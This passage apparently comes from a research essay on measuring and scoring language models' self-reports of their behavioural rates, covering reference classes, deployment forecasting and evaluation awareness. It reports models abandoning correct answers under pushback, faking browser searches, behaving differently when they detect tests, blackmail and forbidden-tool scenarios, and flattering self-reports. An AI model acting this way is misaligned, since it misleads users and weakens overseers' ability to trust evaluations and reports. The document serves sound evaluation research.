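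Suppose outsiders have to predict whether the pushback model will keep or abandon its answer in 300 new conversations, 100 in each condition. They can see the system prompt and everything the user writes. The model gives them an accurate conditional report: "I usually keep correct answers, even when the user claims expertise, but if my instructions ask for warmth I abandon more than half." If they believe it, they will predict "keep" in the first two conditions and "abandon" in the third, and will on average be right in 95 + 70 + 55 = 220 conversations, or 73.3%. How much the report improves their predictions depends on what they would have predicted without it.

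| What the outsider expected beforehand | Accuracy without the report | Accuracy with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model always keeps its answer | 70.0% | 73.3% | 0.11 |
| It gives way to claimed expertise and under the warm prompt | 60.0% | 73.3% | 0.33 |
| It gives way only under the warm prompt | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0 |

One accurate report gets three different scores, including zero with the outsider who already expected what it describes. "I stand by correct answers" would bring no gain with the first outsider, who always predicts "keep". Believing it would lower the third outsider's accuracy from 73.3% to 70%, a gain of about −0.13.

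Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, observed this effect with real explanations. Language models answered yes/no questions and explained their answers, and two other models, the judges, predicted their answers to altered versions of the questions. Explanations written after the answer raised the weaker judge's accuracy by 31.5 points on average but the stronger judge's by only 15.6. The stronger judge needed them less because it was already more accurate without them (62.7% against 40.5% on questions with added background facts, for instance).

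The gain therefore measures how much a description adds to what a particular outsider already knows. This suits an auditor who wants to know whether asking the model is worth the effort. It is an incomplete test of correctness, because a true but unsurprising report scores the same as an irrelevant one. Anyone who wants to reward correct self-reports should also compare them with measured behaviour.

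In the table, the accurate report brings the first outsider a gain of only 0.11, but even someone who knew all three rates exactly could do no better, because the outcome within each condition is partly random. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible gain for two models by running each question many times and scoring a hypothetical predictor that always names the model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the highest possible gain was 77.8% and the measured gain was 35.6%. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Most of the shortfall from 100% in both models therefore came from something other than randomness.

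Their main experiment covered 18 models and seven datasets. A model might read a description of a patient, decide whether the patient had heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predicted its decision about a second patient who differed in at most two features. All 18 models' explanations improved these predictions, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Any competent observer could have provided much of this benefit, though. When the researchers substituted an explanation by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. Only this difference could reflect information a model has about itself that others can't work out from its answer.

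Despite the average gain, roughly 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers exchanged the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The explanation was therefore consistent with the first choice but did not accurately describe the model's disposition.

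Accuracy of this kind also ignores degree. "I abandon 30% of my correct answers" and "I abandon 5%" both lead an outsider to predict "keep" every time, so they produce the same gain. Scoring them differently would require outsiders to state probabilities.

### What "you" refers to

Suppose a user of the warm version asks the model, "How often do you give in if I object?" The model could give at least three answers, depending on what it takes "you" to mean.

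| "You" refers to | Correct answers abandoned after a plain objection |
|---|---|
| The model under the present system prompt | 55% |
| The default persona, with no added instructions | 5% |
| The parameters under any persona | Between 5% and 55% in these tests, perhaps more under other prompts |

"Hardly ever" is an accurate reply about the default persona, yet it would badly mislead this user.

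Philosophers disagree about whether a thing's dispositions depend only on the thing itself. David Lewis thought they do, so exact duplicates have the same dispositions wherever they are. Two running copies of one set of parameters are exact duplicates. On Lewis's view, the system prompt is part of the circumstances, and both copies share one complicated disposition, which includes giving way more often when instructed to be warm. If surroundings can change a thing's dispositions, as Choi and Gundersen's treatment of the wrapped glass implies, then the model with the warm prompt can be more disposed to give way than the model without it.

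Lewis also considered dispositions that belong to two things together. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), he describes a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he and it came together. One can say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the two form a system with its own disposition. In simple cases, he writes, it doesn't matter which. The case is harder when the meeting changes one of the two. Adding a system prompt is rather like this, since it changes how the model responds to everything afterwards. The report "This assistant, with these instructions, gives way 55% of the time" assigns the tendency to the pair, so it is clear which system it describes.

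The appropriate reading depends on who is asking. The user wants to know about the assistant in front of her, so it is natural to answer about the present configuration. A developer deciding whether to sell access to the model needs to know how the parameters behave under prompts that customers haven't yet written. In ordinary conversation, the wording of the question doesn't show which reading is meant, and a training label that doesn't specify one will reward the wrong answer for some of the people who ask.

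Scoring a self-report also assumes that the model has the same parameters, system prompt, sampling temperature, reasoning setting and tools when it answers as when it acts. Testers can easily violate this assumption by accident, for example by asking the question with no system prompt and measuring the behaviour in a finished product. Blandfort and Pawar count versions of one model with and without step-by-step reasoning as separate entries, so their 12 entries come from nine sets of parameters.

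Training can also make this assumption false, even when the prompt stays the same. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour and found that this changed the behaviour, so the tuned models' self-descriptions were partly about the models before tuning. Suppose a model abandons 30% of its correct answers and learns to report 30%. If the same training lowers the rate to 20%, the training label was correct when it was written, but the trained model's report is wrong.

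Even careful testing can't fully match the context of a model's self-report to the context of the behaviour it describes. Testers can hold everything else fixed, but the question is part of the context, and a question about the model itself differs from one about chemistry or tax.

### Matching the question to the behaviour

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they found that people's attitudes predicted their actions poorly. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that many studies had compared general attitudes with specific acts. The *compatibility principle*, as it is now known, holds that a question must be as specific as the behaviour it should predict about the action, its target, the context and the time. In a 1979 test, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women about birth control and recorded whether they used the pill over the next two years. Use of the pill correlated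 at 0.08 with attitudes to birth control in general, and at 0.57 with attitudes to using the pill during the next two years.

"Do you give in to pushback?" is a general question, like the one about birth control in general. A question that matched one of the measured rates would name the action (abandoning a correct answer), the target (a school chemistry question), the context (a user who claims to be a teacher, and no system prompt) and the time (straight after one objection). Conversely, the fair test of a general statement is an average over many occasions, as with Epstein's daily records.

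Blandfort and Pawar provide the nearest equivalent for language models. When they gave a model only a description of the situation and asked how often it would show a behaviour, its estimates correlated with the measured rates at +0.04. Showing it the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24, still only about a quarter of what measurement noise would have allowed. But when they showed it the same questions and asked how often "capable AI agents in general" would show the behaviour, the correlation was +0.28.

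This pattern probably differs from that of the women in the 1979 study, who presumably had plans of their own that a more specific question could bring out. For the models, the specific question seems to have helped mainly because it contained more information about the situation, which any predictor could use. (In tests where a model carries out a long task with tools, the questions showed only the opening state, so a poor prediction there may partly reflect how hard it is to foresee a long interaction.) A fair test of a self-report therefore has to match the question to the behaviour, but a higher score after matching isn't evidence that the model has any special knowledge of itself.

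### What a model does and what it is meant to do

Some general sentences don't describe a tendency. "Bishops move diagonally", an example from Tessler and Goodman, is true because of the rules of chess, and it would still be true if beginners kept moving bishops along the rows by mistake. "I stand by correct answers" can likewise be read as a statement of how the assistant is supposed to behave. Read that way, it may be true under all three conditions, including the one in which the model abandons most of its correct answers. But a pharmacist who relies on the sentence when she disputes a dose will understand it as a prediction.

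The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in 1957 with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but when a list doesn't match the basket, the detective's mistake is in his list, while the shopper's mistake is in what he bought.

Pres and colleagues have a training method for each of these two kinds of correction. Both methods ask a model for a rule about how it handles a type of request, collect its responses to requests of that type, and score how well the rule and the responses agree. *Explanation training* adjusts the model so that its stated rules better predict its existing responses. Under the warm prompt, the pushback model would learn to report that it usually gives way. *Behaviour training* adjusts the model so that its responses follow its stated rules, which would lead the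 pushback model to stop giving way under that prompt.

Either change raises the agreement score equally, so the score can't determine which one is right. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That is a poor policy, since the model would refuse a historian who used the word and help a criminal who avoided it. But an accurate statement of the policy is valuable because it shows auditors where the model will go wrong. Penalising the statement because the policy is bad would teach the model to hide the policy.

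A self-report can separate how the model is meant to behave from how it does behave, for example "I'm supposed to keep correct answers when people object, but if my instructions ask for warmth I abandon more than half of them." A scorer can check the first clause against whatever the developer has published about how the model should behave, and the second against the measured rate of 55%.

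## Which situations should a reported frequency cover?

The figure of 55% describes conversations under the warm prompt and no others. A developer who wants one frequency for the whole model has to average the three rates, and an average needs weights. If $w_c$ is the share of objections that fall in condition $c$, and $r_c$ is the behaviour rate there, the overall rate is

$$r = \sum_c w_c r_c, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1$$

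If the three situations are weighted equally, the pushback model abandons (5 + 30 + 55)/3 = 30% of its correct answers. If instead 80% of objections to correct answers come in plain conversations, 10% from users who claim expertise and 10% under the warm prompt, the overall rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 55 = 12.5%. Both averages are correct, and other weights can give any figure from 5% to 55%, so an overall rate is defined only for a particular choice of weights.

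Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that one person belongs to many groups with different death rates. Our estimate of a man's chance of living another ten years depends on whether we count him among men of fifty or among people with tuberculosis. Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

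### How finely to divide the situations

A frequency reported for too broad a class of situations hides variation. Across Diep's six system prompts, weighted equally, models acknowledge being an AI 58% of the time on average, but five of the six prompts have rates more than 20 points away from that. Dropping the two control prompts lowers the average to 37%, although the models are the same.

Reichenbach's advice, by contrast, leads to narrower and narrower classes. Each one contains fewer conversations, so its rate is harder to measure precisely. The narrowest class contains a single prompt, and a frequency for a single prompt is often close to 0% or 100%. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action. They instructed the models to choose one option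 and sampled 20 replies per request at temperature 1. Even when human respondents split about evenly on a request, on average more than 91% of a model's replies to it recommended the same action.

Suppose pushback works in the same way, and when users claim expertise the model gives way either 5% or 95% of the time, depending on the question. An overall rate of 30% would then mean that it nearly always gives way on about 28% of questions and hardly ever on the rest. Somebody asking a particular question would learn far more from the rate for that question than from the overall rate. But to report it, the model would have to simulate its answer in that one conversation, and the report wouldn't help a user who hasn't yet decided what to ask.

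Training also seems able to improve one of the two abilities without much improving the other. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict features of its own reply to a single prompt, such as the second word, and its accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. The correlation between its general self-reports and its measured behaviour only rose from +0.18 to +0.19.

Between these extremes, a sensible division groups situations by rate. For example, chemistry and physics questions can share a figure if the model gives way equally often on both.

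### Whose conversations should count?

The table applies four candidate classes to the pushback example, with hypothetical weights.

| Reference class | Plain | Claimed expertise | Warm prompt | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's test set | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 30% |
| Traffic across all products | 80% | 10% | 10% | 12.5% |
| One operator: a reference service for pharmacists | 20% | 80% | 0% | 25% |
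| The worst setting tested | 0% | 0% | 100% | 55% |

A fixed test set lets people compare models on the same questions, but the weight each question gets usually depends on how the set was compiled. Blandfort and Pawar's pushback test takes 20 questions from each of 57 subjects, so an average over the test would count every subject equally, however rarely users ask about it. Developers also choose many test prompts because they are difficult. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the Challenging Prompts correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall 54% of the time, little better than chance.

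Ordinary traffic did much better, at 92%. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations between people and an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in these replies and compared the counts with what happened after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for its habit of using the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, which was 21 times as common as forecast.

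Traffic is the natural class of situations for a developer who wants to know how many people a fault will affect. But traffic changes over time, so a frequency taken from it needs a date. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next, though changes to system prompts may explain part of this. Pushback raises a further difficulty when a new model is tested on conversations recorded with an older one, because the older model wrote the answer that the user disputes. The test would measure how readily the new model gives up another model's answer, which may differ from how readily it gives up its own.

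The best figure for the pharmacist in the earlier example is the rate in the service she uses, or the 30% rate for claimed expertise if she has mentioned her profession. She doesn't need the rate on the test set or for the average user. The company that runs the service needs the 25% rate for its service.

The worst setting matters to auditors who want to know how bad things can get. They can find it from a list of settings without weighting them, but each setting they add can raise the maximum and never lower it. The example has no row for a user who claims expertise to the warm version, and the rate there might well be above 55%.

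### Conversations that the developer can't sample

Even a developer with access to real traffic sees only part of it. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data. They left out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, and all API traffic. A frequency from this sample does not cover behaviour under the system prompts that other companies write for their API products. A developer can write and test plausible prompts of this kind, but then has to guess how common each one is.

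Outside researchers have less information on which to base such forecasts. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

Random samples can miss rare settings. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the situations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for it. In the pushback example, suppose that one objection in 10,000 occurs under the warm prompt. A random sample of 10,000 objections would contain about one such case. Testers could instead run 1,000 conversations under the warm prompt, find the 55% rate, and weight it by 0.0001 when calculating the overall rate.

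This works only if the testers already know that the setting exists. The setting also adds only 0.0055 percentage points to the overall frequency, so users of the warm version would learn almost nothing from even a perfectly accurate average.

### Models that recognise a test

A label from a test may also be wrong because the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones and asked which were tests. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

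Williams and colleagues found a wider gap when they asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conversations. It labelled 98.9–100% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. It relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions, and most pushback tests begin with that kind of question.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. In 1.2% to 26.8% of safety-test runs, depending on the type of test, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers' automated monitor was also more likely to flag this suspicion as having affected the model's decisions in the tests.

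It is less clear how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites several studies in which models that said they were being tested refused more requests and got better safety scores. In one experiment, altering the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness changed how often models complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. OpenAI says evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

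A simple model shows what this does to a label. Let $q$ be the share of conversations in which the model suspects a test, and suppose its rate is $r_{\text{aware}}$ in those conversations and $r_{\text{unaware}}$ in the rest. If tests and real use are otherwise alike, then

$$r_{\text{test}} - r_{\text{use}} = (q_{\text{test}} - q_{\text{use}})(r_{\text{aware}} - r_{\text{unaware}})$$

Suppose the pushback model abandons 20% of its correct answers when it suspects a test and 40% when it doesn't. If it suspected a test as often as GPT-5.2 identifies one when asked, the test would understate the real rate by about 19 points. If it suspected a test only as often as GPT-5.2 mentions one in its reasoning, the test would understate the rate by between about 0.2 and 5 points. The error therefore depends heavily on how often a model notices a test without being asked, which is hard to observe.

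More testing of the same kind would remove sampling error, but it won't remove or reveal this error, whatever its size. A model trained to report the test rate would agree with the next round of tests and still mislead its users.

The error can also go the other way. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes cases where Qwen3-32B's reasoning treated a harmful request as a safety test from cases where it treated the request as a capability test, and links the latter to compliance. So a developer who knows that a model has recognised a test still doesn't know which way to correct the label.

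Blandfort and Pawar ran into the problem in a set of scenarios where a model can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in 20 runs of each of the 24 conditions. A label based on these runs would be "never", but Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that the models may have recognised the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

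Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't enough to throw out every run in which the model mentions a test. In all six open models studied, internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. But at most 6.1% of any model's replies to test prompts contained even a weak sign of suspicion, and the internal signal hardly predicted which ones.

A better approach is to make the tests more like real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, takes tasks that its staff had given to the coding assistant Claude Code and reruns them in a test environment. This separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a task arouses suspicion, it will presumably do so in real use too, so it raises $q_{\text{test}}$ and $q_{\text{use}}$ equally and causes no error, because the formula depends only on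 the difference between them. Williams and colleagues' replayed conversations also did well, with rates of suspicion within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic on all three of their measures.

### Moving a rate from one set of situations to another

A developer who can't sample the right conversations may want to rely on a rate measured in similar ones. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) treats the gap between benchmark and real performance as a sum of parts, one for each assumption that fails. For pushback, these might include the assumptions that users object only once and that operators don't ask for warmth. The sum is approximate because the size of each part depends on the order in which one drops the assumptions. It is more useful for deciding which assumption to test first than for correcting the measured rate.

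Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write 25 short conversation scripts as stand-in scenarios from a short description of each condition. The model under test went through every script twice, and another model judged whether the behaviour occurred. The resulting rates correlated with the benchmark rates at only +0.14 on average across nine evaluations, and they were 11 percentage points too low on average. The correlation was +0.29 for pushback and −0.15 on a test where models can cheat for points.

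The exception was the set of blackmail and leaking scenarios, where the correlation was +0.56. It fell to +0.27 when the scenario writer was given the original test material. The new scenarios copied the format of the originals, an inbox full of emails, but mostly lost what had led models to misbehave. In the scenarios where a person could die, models behaved well in nearly all of the copies, though some had misbehaved at rates of up to 85% in the originals. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the short description did better because it led the writer straight to the decision the model had to make.

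The low correlation shows that two sets of conversations can fit the same description, such as "the user disputes a correct answer", and still rank a model's weak spots differently. It doesn't show that the benchmark was good and the stand-in scenarios were bad, because each is only one sample of the situations that fit the description. Since a description in words is not enough to recover the rate, a frequency label should be tied to the conversations that produced it.

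Replaying real conversations preserved rates much better, with Williams and colleagues' forecasts correlating with the real rates at 0.91. The two correlations aren't directly comparable, though, because Williams and colleagues compared different kinds of misbehaviour on a logarithmic scale, and some kinds were many times more common than others. Blandfort and Pawar ranked conditions within a single behaviour, where the differences are smaller.

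### One number, a range or a small table

A single frequency is at least easy to remember. The table below compares five ways to report the pushback rates, assuming that 80% of objections arise in plain conversations and 10% in each of the other two conditions. The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the reported figure that applies to a user and the true rate in that user's condition.

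| Report | Typical error |
|---|---|
| "30%" | 23.7 points |
| "12.5%" | 16.0 points |
| "30% if you claim expertise, otherwise 11%" | 14.9 points |
| "55% if my instructions ask for warmth, otherwise 8%" | 7.5 points |
| All three rates | 0 |

Mentioning expertise barely reduces the error compared with giving the plain average, while mentioning warmth halves it. Users rarely see the system prompt, but the model receives it, so it could report the frequency that applies, "about 55%" in the warm version and "about 8%" elsewhere. Either answer is as short as a single average and much more accurate.

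Users who see a range such as "between 5% and 55%, depending on the situation" learn that the situation matters. But the range would be the same whether the warm prompt accounts for half of all objections or one in 10,000, and a user with an ordinary question may become needlessly suspicious. The ends of the range also depend on which settings people thought to test.

A full table suits auditors and the companies that write system prompts, who can look up the row they need. But it quickly becomes unmanageable, because ten yes-or-no features of a conversation make 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 1,000 times would take over a million conversations. Few people would read such a table in a chat window. A developer can shorten it by merging rows with similar rates and keeping a separate row for any setting that is common or unusually bad, even if that setting barely affects the average.

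## How well do models now describe their own tendencies?

All of these reports depend on measured rates, and measuring them takes the most work. If a model could state its own rates accurately, developers could skip much of the testing and just reward the model for answering truthfully. Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that current models can't do this. When asked about their own tendencies, they give roughly the answer an informed outsider would give about AI assistants in general, but more flattering to themselves. They can do better at predicting a single reply, especially after training.

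### Predicting nine behaviours

Blandfort and Pawar ran the most detailed test, using nine public evaluations. Besides pushback, these cover knowledge of school and university subjects, choosing a wrong exam answer because it earns more points, and treating applicants differently by age, sex or race. They also cover lying or using a forbidden tool under pressure, breaking an airline's rules when a customer insists, transferring that customer to a human agent, and the blackmail and leaking scenarios.

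Researchers measured how often each of 12 model entries showed the behaviour in each condition. They then described the condition to the model and asked how many times out of 100 it would act that way. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions.

The measured rates contain noise, so even a predictor that knew every true rate would score below 1. If a model answers 15 of 20 chemistry questions correctly, testers have only 15 chances to see it give way, and a true rate of 30% will often come out 12 points too high or too low. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the limit that noise puts on the score, called the *noise ceiling*, by simulating each measurement many times. If two simulated measurements of the same true rates correlate at $R$, the true rates themselves correlate with either one at about $\sqrt{R}$. They left out any pairing of model and evaluation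 with a ceiling below about 0.71, where noise makes up half of the variation. They also left out pairings in which the model never showed the behaviour, since these have no differences to predict.

The researchers used some of the conditions to choose the wording of their questions, then scored the predictions once on the rest. Before scoring, they wrote down 13 expected results. Nine came out as stated, one did so partly, and three did not.

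| Basis of the prediction | Pushback | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself, sees a description | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, sees a description | +0.19 | +0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself, sees the exact questions | +0.37 | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, sees the exact questions | +0.43 | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact questions | +0.43 | +0.35 |
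| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.67 | +0.53 |

The pushback model from the running example shows why we need the comparisons with other models and with agents in general. It abandons 5%, 30% and 55% of its correct answers in the three conditions. Suppose a predictor that has never seen this model guesses 10%, 20% and 40% from general knowledge of AI assistants. Its guesses correlate with the true rates at 0.98. A model that gave these figures when asked about itself would seem to have accurate self-knowledge, though it would only be repeating common knowledge about assistants.

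A model that knows itself should predict its own behaviour better than a prediction made without that knowledge, but in the table the models' answers about themselves never do. (Other models' answers have a small unfair advantage, because averaging several predictions cancels some of their errors.) Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. When the models could see the exact questions, their answers correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and +0.25 with that of the other models.

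The most accurate prediction, at +0.53, came from averaging the other models' measured rates, without using any self-reports. This requires testing those models in the same conditions, so it can't replace testing altogether. But an auditor who has results for several similar models will learn more about an untested model from those results than from asking it.

### How much is specific to one model

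These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because knowledge of oneself would then be the same thing as knowledge of assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour is specific to one model. Let $r_{\text{pool}}$ be the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and let $c$ be the noise ceiling. Then

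$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Dividing the correlation by the ceiling $c$ corrects for noise in the model's own rates. The square of this ratio is the share of the model's real variation that the other models' behaviour accounts for, and the rest is specific to the model. For example, if the ceiling is 0.9 and the other models' average correlates with the model's rates at 0.72, the ratio is 0.8, so the other models account for 64% of the variation and 36% is specific to this one.

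The table gives this share for six of the nine evaluations, together with the correlations that models reached when they saw the exact questions.

| Behaviour | Conditions | Model-specific share | Asked about itself | Asked about agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering correctly | 23 | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 |
| Choosing a wrong answer for points | 23 | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Using a forbidden tool | 10 | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 |
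| Handing a customer to a human agent | 7 | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| Treating demographic groups differently | 33 | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| Breaking the airline's rules | 7 | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 |

Models find the same school subjects hard, so a model has almost nothing distinctive to know about its own scores. Predicting them no better than it predicts other models' scores is therefore not a failure. The null result for demographic bias is more informative because about three quarters of the variation there is specific to the individual model. Even so, asking the model about itself brought no gain over asking about agents in general. With the forbidden tool, asking about agents in general worked far better than asking the model about itself.

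The two airline tests are harder to interpret because they are among the least precisely measured. Each has only seven conditions, and over seven points two unrelated quantities will correlate more strongly than ±0.75 about once in 20 times. In both tests, the question about the model itself did better by 0.20 and the model-specific share is large, so the advantage could reflect self-knowledge where there is most to know about a single model. But the advantage was absent in the conditions that Blandfort and Pawar had used to choose their methods. The model-specific share may also be overstated, because the formula doesn't correct for noise in the other models' average.

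The share is an upper limit on what a model could report, because a model may be unable to describe some of its stable peculiarities. The share also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

Blandfort and Pawar calculated how much each method adds once the other models' behaviour is known. Answers based on a description added nothing detectable (+0.04, 95% interval −0.06 to +0.14). Answers based on the exact questions added 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20), mainly on pushback and demographic bias. This small gain may reflect a little self-knowledge, or it may come from reading the questions closely and noticing something that the other models' average misses, which an unrelated model could also do.

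### Attempts to draw out more

Models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour when other models saw the same records. When models saw their own measured rates in some conditions and had to predict the rest, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, reached +0.28. Claude might simply be better at reading such records, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six smaller models each read the records of all six. Predictions correlated with behaviour at +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another model's.

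The six models were also asked about one another by name. Llama-3.3-70B scored +0.07 at predicting its own strengths across school subjects, while the other five models scored between +0.29 and +0.50 at predicting Llama's.

The study did not detect any improvement in newer and larger models. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, self-reports by Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller models (interval −0.12 to +0.17). This interval allows a modest improvement, and Blandfort and Pawar had expected to be able to rule out a smaller one. Where the larger models were better at predicting their own behaviour, they were also better at predicting that of other models.

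Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know their own tendencies but withhold them. They found no general hidden knowledge, although they say their methods can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. One method came from surveys about embarrassing behaviour, in which researchers give people a list of behaviours and ask only how many apply. Half of the people get a list with the sensitive item added, and the difference between the two averages gives an estimate of how common it is, without anyone admitting to it. When Blandfort and Pawar tried this with six models on four evaluations, the estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with the models' behaviour. Llama 4 Maverick became more accurate about its use of forbidden tools when it was asked in slang and told that models do this all the time, but the same prompt failed with other models.

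### A shift in the model's favour

Asking models about themselves had one consistent effect, which was to make their predictions more flattering. On the six evaluations in which a high rate is bad, models predicted rates for themselves that averaged 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general (95% interval 11 to 19). When models could see the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, models gave themselves rates 7 points higher. On demographic bias, where neither direction is flattering, the gap was only 3 points. A general habit of giving low numbers wouldn't produce this pattern.

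The 15-point figure is the difference between two answers, either of which can be inaccurate. The gap was largest, at 32 points, on the test that offers extra points for wrong answers. There the models' predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their predictions about agents in general were 31 points too high. On PropensityBench, both were far too low, by 42 points for themselves and 35 for agents in general. A clearer sign of bias is that predictions from a description were too low on average for every harmful behaviour. Across all nine evaluations, self-reports were 19 points too low, compared with 7 points for predictions about agents in general.

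Asking about agents in general instead of the model itself therefore removes much of the bias, but it doesn't make individual predictions more accurate. The average error, ignoring direction, was 27 points for the question about agents in general and 25 for self-reports. Blandfort and Pawar compared the two questions after seeing the test results, and they present the comparison as descriptive. They had predicted beforehand that no evaluation's self-reports would be too high on average.

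The answers suggest one cause, which is that a model asked about itself tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", instead of estimating a frequency. In a follow-up with six models, 72% of the answers to "would you" questions were exactly 0. The share fell to 49% when the researchers changed only the subject of the question to AI agents in general. When asked about assistants in general, the same model estimates a frequency and may mention, for example, that assistants give a lot of weight to a user's confidence.

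More explicit questions can make models' self-predictions less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time. After the researchers explained that the test counts how often a model picks a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to 0%. The prediction from DeepSeek's small model fell from 44% to 8%. An auditor may therefore get a more accurate answer by describing the situation without naming the misbehaviour she is looking for.

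### Limits of the study

Blandfort and Pawar list several reasons for caution. They used only public evaluations, and the models did little or no step-by-step reasoning. Long tasks with tools were too expensive to run many times, and the best-behaved frontier models often never misbehaved in them, possibly because they recognised a test. The use of public evaluations probably doesn't explain the poor results, because models may have read about these evaluations in training, which should make prediction easier.

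Blandfort and Pawar also note that asking for a single percentage may lose information about conditions. Their conditions for pushback are subjects, and a person who gives in too easily probably couldn't rank 23 subjects by how readily she gives in on each. In the running example, pushback differs by as much as 50 points depending on the user's claim of expertise and the system prompt. A model might be able to report differences of that kind even if it can't report how its pushback differs between anthropology and astronomy. Their results don't settle this, since none of their evaluations measures pushback with and without a request for warmth.

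### Questionnaires built for language models

The comparisons so far have been between conditions within one model. Questionnaires usually test whether differences between models' self-reports match differences in their behaviour, for example whether the model whose self-report is the most cautious also behaves the most cautiously.

Researchers have often given models personality questionnaires written for people, and the scores have predicted behaviour poorly. That could be because traits such as extraversion don't fit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) avoids this problem by using 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. A statistical analysis of which answers varied together produced five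 traits, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

The questionnaire did very well on the usual internal checks, with models answering consistently and the same five traits appearing in separate halves of the data. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the models to 20 ordinary prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same traits, and three language models rated all 2,500.

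Across the five traits, the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average (interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the human ratings would have capped the correlation for any single trait at between 0.55 and 0.78, still far above 0.09. The human ratings correlated much better with those from the rating models, at 0.51, so there were real differences between models that self-reports could have matched.

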